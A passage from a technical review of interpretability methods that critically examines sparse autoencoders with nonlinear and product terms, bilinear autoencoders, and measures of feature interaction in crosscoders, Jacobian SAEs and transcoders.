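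Claflin writes that the nonlinear part achieves a 16.5% improvement with 3% of the parameters. The 16.5% is the nonlinear part's share of the total improvement (8.6 out of 51.9). Claflin acknowledges that most of this share overlaps with what the linear part achieves. Adding the nonlinear part after the linear part is in place improves the KL measure by only one more percentage point.

### Why a linear correction should add nothing

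Claflin suggests that the correction captures both truly non-linear combinations and underspecified ones that a much larger sparse autoencoder might learn. The definition of the linear part leads to a stronger conclusion. If $D$ is the autoencoder's decoder matrix and $W$ contains the linear part's output vectors, then together they produce

$$D f + W f = (D + W) f$$

An ordinary autoencoder with the same encoder and $D + W$ as its decoder would give the same output. The linear part therefore cannot represent anything new, and its success must come from how the two versions were trained or compared.

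In the first experiment, the baseline used only the 250 strongest latents for each token. Claflin also reports an ordinary 50,000-latent autoencoder without this restriction, which explained 86.4% of the variance and had an error of 0.136. If the errors are on the same scale, the corrected reconstruction's error of 0.281 was still about twice as large. The linear part may mostly have adjusted the remaining latents to compensate for the omitted ones.

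The joint model raises a similar difficulty, since its error of 0.162 is also higher than 0.136. Claflin doesn't explain why the baseline in this comparison had an error of 0.275. It may have needed more training, since both versions used only 5 million tokens, compared with at least 300 million for PolySAE. Having two decoder matrices can speed up training because they receive the same gradient. With the Adam optimiser that Claflin used, both take the same step, so their sum moves about twice as fast. A higher learning rate or longer training might have given the ordinary autoencoder much of the same gain.

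The same redundancy weakens Claflin's evidence that the joint model sorts its latents into two kinds. The squared length of the weight vectors was around 0.05 for some latents and around 0.37 for others, and the latents with shorter vectors had 83% of their weight in the correction parts, compared with 71% for the rest. Claflin interprets this as a natural division between identity and integration. But training can move weight from $D$ to $W$ without changing the output, so how the weight is split between them need not reflect anything in OpenLLaMA. A latent with a smaller direct contribution also has a larger share left for the other parts almost by definition.

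The best evidence for the nonlinear part comes from an intervention. Claflin trained another sparse autoencoder, with 7,500 latents, on the 300-number representation inside the nonlinear part. One latent's response depended on the combination of formality (formal or informal) and emotion (emotional or neutral) in the text. Fixing this latent at various strengths changed the model's scores for words such as "therefore", "devastated" and "totally", and the effect of formality depended on emotion (p = 0.027). Fixing a control latent or changing the linear part had no such effect.

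This shows that the nonlinear part can carry information about a combination of properties. However, the evidence comes from one latent, selected from 7,500 because it responded most to the experimental conditions, and its effects on the word scores were very small. Claflin could not tell what such latents mean from the text that activated them most, which was often the word "that" or a closing bracket.

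### Were the ordinary autoencoders matched?

PolySAE's baseline has the same width, number of active latents and training data as PolySAE, and the 3% difference in parameters is equivalent to only about 450 extra latents on GPT-2. However, its linear decoder differs in form from the linear part of PolySAE's decoder. The comparison can therefore support a claim about PolySAE as a whole, but it can't yet isolate the effect of the interaction terms.

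Claflin compares models of the same width, but the joint version is about 48% larger than the autoencoder alone, with 32.3% of its 496 million parameters in the added parts. An ordinary autoencoder with as many parameters would have about 74,000 latents instead of 50,000. Claflin trained an ordinary autoencoder on the leftover error as a control, but gives no error figures for it. The joint model is also far less sparse than PolySAE, with 1,024 active latents per token. Claflin does not state the L0 of the autoencoder that produced the 0.275 figure.

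In one experiment, Koromilas and colleagues varied dictionary width from about 2,000 to 16,000 latents and plotted the range of probing scores against the number of active latents. PolySAE scored higher than ordinary dictionaries throughout, its lead grew with the number of active latents, and its scores depended less on width. They describe a clear separation when many latents are active, which suggests that making an ordinary dictionary eight times as wide did not close the gap in those cases.

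Probing is a poor test of the effect of width, though, because feature splitting means that a classifier that reads one or a few latents may not improve even if a wider dictionary captures more. The plot also merges the widths into a single band, so it doesn't show whether PolySAE's lead shrinks as the ordinary dictionary widens. To find out whether a larger dictionary can capture the same structure, we would need reconstruction errors for ordinary dictionaries 10 or 100 times wider than PolySAE's, at the same L0, and a check of whether their extra latents cover the pairs that PolySAE represents with products.

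Adding product terms could still take less compute than widening the dictionary. PolySAE adds about 20% to training time on GPT-2, far less than training a dictionary 19 times as wide would add. However, Claflin warns that the compute needed to train the factorization machine grows faster than linearly with the number of latents, and expects this to be an obstacle for dictionaries with millions of latents.

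### Multiplying coordinates instead of latents

Bilinear autoencoders put the multiplication in a different place. Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, multiply two linear readings of the activation to get the strength of each latent:

$$f_i = (l_i \cdot x)(r_i \cdot x)$$

where $l_i$ and $r_i$ are learned vectors. The autoencoder then tries to reconstruct every product of two coordinates of $x$, written $x \otimes x$, instead of $x$ itself. For Qwen3-0.6B, whose activations have 1,024 numbers, that makes about a million products. Training never has to list them, because the squared error expands into dot products between much shorter vectors:

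$$\Big\lVert x \otimes x - \sum_i f_i\, l_i \otimes r_i \Big\rVert^2 = \lVert x \rVert^4 - 2\sum_i f_i^2 + \sum_{i,j} f_i f_j\,(l_i \cdot l_j)(r_i \cdot r_j)$$

Products of coordinates are not the same as interactions between features. If a model only adds two features, so that $x = a\,u + b\,v$, then

$$x \otimes x = a^2\, u \otimes u + ab\,(u \otimes v + v \otimes u) + b^2\, v \otimes v$$

The product $ab$ appears even though the activation contains no interaction term. A bilinear latent for this product would show that the two features occur together, but it would not rule out the strong linear representation hypothesis. PolySAE's products, by contrast, would improve the reconstruction only if the sum of its latents missed part of $x$.

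The different target also makes errors hard to compare. Dooms and Gauderis call their own comparison with a TopK autoencoder unfair and derive a correction. If the ordinary error is $s$ and the reconstruction has about the right length, the error in the products is roughly $2s - s^2/2$, so an error of 0.20 becomes 0.38. After this correction, the bilinear versions did better in most layers of the model.

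The corrected comparison is still not matched for sparsity. The TopK autoencoder had 50 active latents, while the bilinear ones had a sparsity penalty but no hard limit on active latents. When Dooms and Gauderis imposed a limit, they needed more than 500 active latents to get competitive results. This is partly due to the target, since the sum of 50 features produces 1,275 different squares and products.

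Bilinear autoencoders are more promising for finding feature manifolds. Dooms and Gauderis grouped latents that worked together in the reconstruction and plotted each group's activations in its three main dimensions. The first digits of years, for example, formed an off-centre circle. They inspected about 50 groups by eye. Most concepts looked mainly linear, but roughly half of the groups also had some non-linear structure.

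Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, build this grouping into training. A composite latent adds up several squared readings, each with its own weight:

$$z_i = \sum_j c_{ij}\,(w_j \cdot x)^2$$

If a latent has two perpendicular directions with equal weights, $z_i$ has the same value at every point on a circle in their plane. One latent can therefore detect the whole circle of weekdays, where an ordinary dictionary would use four or seven. The latent's strength doesn't show which day it is, but a researcher can find the day by projecting the activation onto the latent's plane.

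On Qwen 3.5 with 0.8 billion parameters, composite latents had a lower error than latents with a single square, and latents with no limit on the number of squares had the lowest error. We would expect this order from flexibility alone, because each type includes the previous one as a special case. Five dimensions were enough to describe most composite latents, while the unlimited ones usually spread over many more. Dooms and colleagues say that the simpler structure appears only when the design requires it, so we cannot assume that the low dimension of composite latents is a property of Qwen.

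They also argue that a squared latent is far more selective than a linear one with the same threshold. For a random activation of length 1, a squared reading above 0.5 is much rarer than a plain reading above 0.5, and the gap grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. But a squared reading above 0.5 is the same as a plain reading above 0.71 or below −0.71, so a linear latent with a threshold of 0.71 would be just as selective on the positive side.

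Dooms and colleagues trained autoencoders with different sparsity penalties and found that individual latents agreed only 15% to 50% between them, although the space the latents covered together agreed more than 90% when the penalties were similar. Adding products has therefore not produced a unique list of units, a problem ordinary dictionaries also have. Dooms and colleagues have not yet tested whether removing a latent, or moving an activation along a latent's shape, changes the model's output, so it is unclear whether Qwen uses these shapes in its computation.

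## Interactions in the model's computation that reconstruction does not measure

PolySAE's products describe what a single activation contains. Features can also interact when the model computes one activation from another, even if both activations are ordinary sums of features. A dictionary could then reconstruct both perfectly without showing how the model computed the second from the first.

### The linear interaction assumption

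Take the earlier example of an MLP that adds "plays basketball" when an activation contains both "Michael" and "Jordan", and suppose that a single neuron does the work. "Michael" adds 1.0 to the neuron's input, "Jordan" adds 0.8, and the neuron has an offset of −1.5. A ReLU then gives these outputs:

| Features present | Input to the ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −1.5 | 0 |
| "Michael" | −0.5 | 0 |
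| "Jordan" | −0.7 | 0 |
| Both | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Each feature alone leaves the neuron off, so adding up their separate effects predicts an output of 0 instead of 0.3.

A complete description of a model as a sum of features requires both the linear representation hypothesis, which covers only the activations, and the linear interaction assumption. Under the second assumption, the model's non-linear steps act on features nearly one at a time, so the combined effect of several features is about the sum of their separate effects. Reconstruction error should be high if the linear representation hypothesis is false, but it can be zero if only the linear interaction assumption is false.

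A non-linear neuron doesn't always violate this assumption. With an offset of +1.0, the neuron in the example would be on in all four cases, and each name would add the same amount whether or not the other was present. Two features can interact at a ReLU neuron only if adding or removing them moves the neuron across its threshold.

Features can also interact through attention. To complete "The first letter of January is", an attention head has to move information about the letter J from "January" to the last token, which depends on features at both positions. A crosscoder can show that this information is present at the last token without showing which features caused the head to move it there.

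### Compact proofs

Compact proofs offer one way to measure interaction. They turn an explanation of a model into a guarantee about its performance. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Running a model on all 16.8 million possible inputs proves its exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92%, but takes about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations. Knowing that the models attended mostly to larger numbers and copied them made shorter proofs possible. One proof took about $2^{25}$ operations and guaranteed at least 95.3% accuracy. Another relied more heavily on the explanation and took only $2^{21}$ operations, but guaranteed at least 70.2%.

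A short proof has to assume the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. A better explanation leaves out less, so a proof of the same length gives a stronger guarantee. Gross and colleagues found that the main obstacle is that these worst-case assumptions build up from one part of the model to the next, which can make the guarantee worthless even when the actual errors are small.

### From a proof to a measure of interaction

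*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* applies this approach to crosscoders, whose shared latents make it possible to follow errors from layer to layer. Let $u$ be the vector of latent strengths, $W^l u$ the reconstruction of layer $l$, and $f$ the function that the model computes between layers $l-1$ and $l$. If the reconstruction of layer $l-1$ is off by at most $\varepsilon$, the error at layer $l$ is at most

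$$K\varepsilon + \lVert f(W^{l-1}u) - W^l u \rVert$$

where $K$ is the largest factor by which $f$ can magnify a difference between two inputs. The second term takes the reconstruction of one layer, runs it through the model's next step, and compares the result with the reconstruction of the next layer. To bound this term cheaply, the proof replaces $f$ with a sum of functions that each depend on only one latent. The error from this replacement is the part that the researchers attribute to interaction.

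For an MLP, they use the simplest replacement, which keeps one latent per neuron. Let $c_{jk}$ be the contribution of latent $j$ to the input of neuron $k$, which is the latent's strength times the dot product of its direction with the neuron's input weights. For each neuron and token, the proof finds the latent $i$ with the largest contribution in absolute value and ignores the others. A ReLU's output never changes by more than its input does, so ignoring latent $j$ changes the neuron's output by at most $|c_{jk}|$. The interaction metric is this bound, scaled by the length of the neuron's output weights $w_k$ and by a factor $N$ based on the average size of the layer's activations:

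$$I_k(i,j) = \frac{\lVert w_k \rVert}{N}\, |c_{jk}|$$

In the basketball example, "Michael" is the strongest feature, so the metric is proportional to 0.8, the contribution from "Jordan".

The metric can overstate interaction because it ignores the neuron's offset. With an offset of +1.0 the two features simply add, and with −5 the neuron never turns on, but the metric gives 0.8 in both cases. The Shapley–Taylor index, an established measure of interaction, avoids this by comparing the neuron's outputs. For two features, it is

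$$F(\text{both}) - F(\text{Michael}) - F(\text{Jordan}) + F(\text{neither})$$

This gives 0.3 for the original neuron and 0 for the other two. Calculating the index exactly takes exponentially longer as more latents become active, so the researchers estimated it from samples and used it as a check. Removing latents according to either measure had similar effects on the language model.

### Concentrating each neuron's input

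The main experiments used TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small model that writes simple stories. Its crosscoder had 1,536 latents, twice the width of the residual stream, with 20 active on an average token. At a typical neuron, the strongest latent made up 30% of the total input from latents, measured in absolute value, compared with 5% if 20 latents contributed equally. The other latents together still supplied most of the input.

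The researchers then trained crosscoders with a penalty on the average size of all contributions except the strongest at each neuron. This raised the strongest latent's share from 30% to 60% with essentially no increase in reconstruction loss. Larger penalties raised it to 80% with a 20% increase in loss, and to 92% with a 25% increase. The penalty also moved contributions from pairs of latents to single ones, as measured by the Shapley–Taylor index.

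To test whether the strongest latents carry the computation, the researchers kept only the strongest latent's contribution at each neuron in the second of the model's four layers. With a moderate penalty, this preserved 63% of the loss recovered by the full reconstruction, compared with 10% in the standard crosscoder. Different neurons can have different strongest latents, so a token may still need more than one latent.

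All these runs used the same language model and the same crosscoder width, so much of the interaction measured in the standard crosscoder comes from the particular latents it learned. A different dictionary of the same size can describe the same computation with latents that act more independently.

The penalty does not remove interaction from every model. The researchers also tried it on a transformer trained on modular addition, in which each neuron needs both a sine and a cosine component. In that model, reconstruction broke down once the strongest latent's share passed 60%. This control suggests that the penalty can't simply hide an interaction that the model depends on.

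The penalty that raised reconstruction loss by only 20% halved how much of the language model's loss the full reconstruction of the second layer recovered. Recovery also fell with depth, from over 90% in the first layer to 13% in the last, so interactions between latents in the last layer may reveal little about the model.

It is also unclear what a high interaction score means for a particular pair of latents. The highest-scoring pair in a heavily penalised crosscoder was a latent for "liked" and one for "loved", whose directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.90. These look more like two versions of one feature than parts of a compound such as Michael Jordan. The scores are still informative. When the researchers grouped latents by interaction, GPT-4o picked the correct description of a group from five options 66% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

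The method has so far given meaningful bounds only for individual MLP layers. Across the whole model, the errors are too large for the proof to guarantee anything. The method also lacks a full treatment of attention and layer normalisation, and its formula assumes one dominant latent per neuron. The researchers propose extending the formula to several dominant latents, using Shapley–Taylor indices for the interactions between them.

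### Connections between two dictionaries

A more direct approach is to train one dictionary on an MLP's input and another on its output, then study how the latents in the first determine those in the second. In an informal experiment on Pythia-70M, researchers did this by predicting the strengths of the output latents with a linear map and with a small MLP. The linear map's error was less than 0.001 above the small MLP's for 78% of output latents in layer 1 and for 96% to 99% in layers 2 to 5.

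Some of the linear connections were easy to interpret. One output latent was active on "former", "old" and "young", at about 0.26, 0.23 and 0.10 times the strengths of the input latents for those words, respectively. Another responded to "said" when there was no earlier quotation mark, by adding a general latent for "said" and subtracting a latent for "said" after a quotation. The worst exceptions included latents with extremely strong activations on the first few tokens of a text or its first punctuation mark.

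These percentages probably overstate how linear the MLPs are. The researchers called their threshold somewhat arbitrary. They also scaled errors by layer instead of by latent, so a rarely active latent could pass only because its average error was small under both maps. A linear map can also do well when two features nearly always occur together, because the data then contain few examples of either one alone.

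Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, train the two dictionaries together to make the connections between them sparse. They use the Jacobian, a table of slopes $J_{ij}$ that gives how fast output latent $i$ changes with input latent $j$. If $x$ and $y$ are the MLP's input and output, the loss is

$$\text{MSE}(x,\hat{x}) + \text{MSE}(y,\hat{y}) + \frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}|J_{ij}|$$

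where MSE is the mean squared error and $k$ is the number of active latents in each dictionary. With $k = 32$, at most 1,024 slopes can be non-zero on a token, which makes the calculation practical. Training a pair took about twice as long as training one ordinary autoencoder.

On Pythia-410M, the penalty greatly reduced the number of large slopes with only a slight loss in reconstruction quality. The reduction was greater in the trained model than in a copy with random weights, so the sparse connections seem to reflect something the model learned.

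Farnik and colleagues also varied one input latent at a time while holding the others fixed. Of 10,000 responses, 88% were straight lines, 10% had a threshold and were straight above it, and 2% had some other shape. These results are weaker support for the linear interaction assumption than they appear, because the test can't detect the most basic interaction, a product of two latents. The product $ab$ is a straight line in $a$ when $b$ is fixed, and in $b$ when $a$ is fixed.

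An interaction would make the slope for one latent depend on the others. Farnik and colleagues report statistics for Pythia-410M that suggest this happens. Across pairs of latents, the median size of the slope was 0.00068, and its median standard deviation between tokens was 0.00026, almost 40% as large. In two smaller Pythia models, the ratio was about 25%. These ratios are rough because half of the pairs in Pythia-410M were active together on six tokens or fewer. Most responses to a single latent are straight lines, so much of the variation probably comes from the rest of the activation.

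### The right output from the wrong computation

Researchers can also train a dictionary on the model's computation. A transcoder, the subject of *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), takes an MLP's input and predicts its output as a sparse sum of latent directions. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares a transcoder with an ordinary autoencoder trained only on the MLP's output, using a model whose MLP outputs are sparse sums of known vectors. The transcoder's error was about a quarter of the autoencoder's, and its directions had a 53% higher average cosine similarity to the known vectors.

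A transcoder can predict the right output without computing it the way the model does. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives the example of a layer that computes the absolute value of each coordinate of its input separately. Two latents per coordinate can do this exactly, because $|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$, and transcoders usually learned this solution. Olah then made 5% of the training data a single repeated input with 1 in the first three coordinates and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder learned a latent for that whole input, since activating one latent incurs a lower sparsity penalty than activating three.

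This latent makes each of the three outputs depend on all three inputs, an interaction that the original layer does not have. Penalising differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the layer's largely solved the problem in this example. Olah calls the result very preliminary and doubts that the two Jacobians should match perfectly in a real model, because superposition adds small slopes that a good explanation can leave out.

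A dictionary can also reconstruct activations perfectly while leaving out a step of the model's computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* studies transcoders whose latents read from one layer and can write to all later ones. The test model computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), with the XORs in its first layer and the AND in its second. With enough pressure towards sparsity, the transcoder reconstructed both layers perfectly without activating any latents in the second. Instead, four of its first-layer latents acted much like a lookup table, each responding to one of the four input combinations that make the whole expression true.

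Sparsity favours latents for combinations here too, so a wider dictionary's error can fall while its account of the computation gets worse.

### Whether width reduces interaction

Published measurements of interaction cover much narrower dictionaries than the reconstruction studies. The crosscoder experiments used dictionaries up to eight times as wide as the residual stream, or 6,144 latents for the main model. They covered TinyStories models of up to 124 million parameters and Pythia models of 14 million to 1 billion. The trade-off between reconstruction and the strongest latent's share stayed similar throughout, but the researchers do not report that width alone reduced interaction.

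In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) studied much wider dictionaries but measured stability instead of interaction. At each width, they trained two transcoders, each with 64 active latents, on one layer of Gemma 3 4B from different random starting points. They counted a latent as stable if the other transcoder had a latent with similar reading and writing directions.

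| Latents | Stable latents | Share of activations from stable latents |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 30% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 25% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 22% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 20% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 14% |

Making the dictionary about 32 times as wide only slightly more than doubled the number of stable latents. At the largest width, almost half of the stable latents closely matched individual MLP neurons.

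Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared the Jacobian of a transcoder with about 262,000 latents to the MLP's own Jacobian and found a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. The latents that matched neurons reached about 0.3 on their own, while all the other latents together reached only 0.05. Most latents therefore helped predict the MLP's output without reproducing how that output responds to small changes in the input. In a separate test, keeping only the most active neurons and adding a trained linear correction preserved Gemma's predictions better than transcoders did, despite a much higher fraction of variance unexplained (FVU).

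These results are a good reason to doubt that width alone will reveal the model's computation, but the training method also matters. Many of the unstable latents stayed close to their random starting directions, so better training might make more of them stable. When Shabalin and Piotrowski initialized a transcoder's latents at the neurons' directions, the share whose reading direction resembled a neuron rose from 11% to 92% at the same width. This transcoder reached the same loss faster, so reconstruction error does not distinguish the two dictionaries, even though they are very different. The Jacobian comparison used a single width, so it does not show whether a wider transcoder would match the MLP better.

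Even if interaction fell as dictionaries widened, this might be because the dictionaries had memorised combinations. A wider dictionary could replace the latents for "Michael" and "Jordan" with one for "Michael Jordan", which would add 1.8 to the neuron's input and turn it on by itself. The interaction metric would drop from 0.8 to 0, but the dictionary would no longer show that the neuron needed both names. In the extreme case, a dictionary with one latent per datapoint would have no interactions between latents.

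A compact proof gets longer as the dictionary grows, because it has to describe the effect of every latent separately. With one latent per datapoint, it would be about as long as a proof that runs the model on all the data. Lower interaction would therefore be a reason to prefer a larger dictionary only if the proof stayed much shorter than that. A fair comparison would also apply the interaction penalty at every width, since the penalty can halve the share of a neuron's input that comes from weaker latents without adding any latents.
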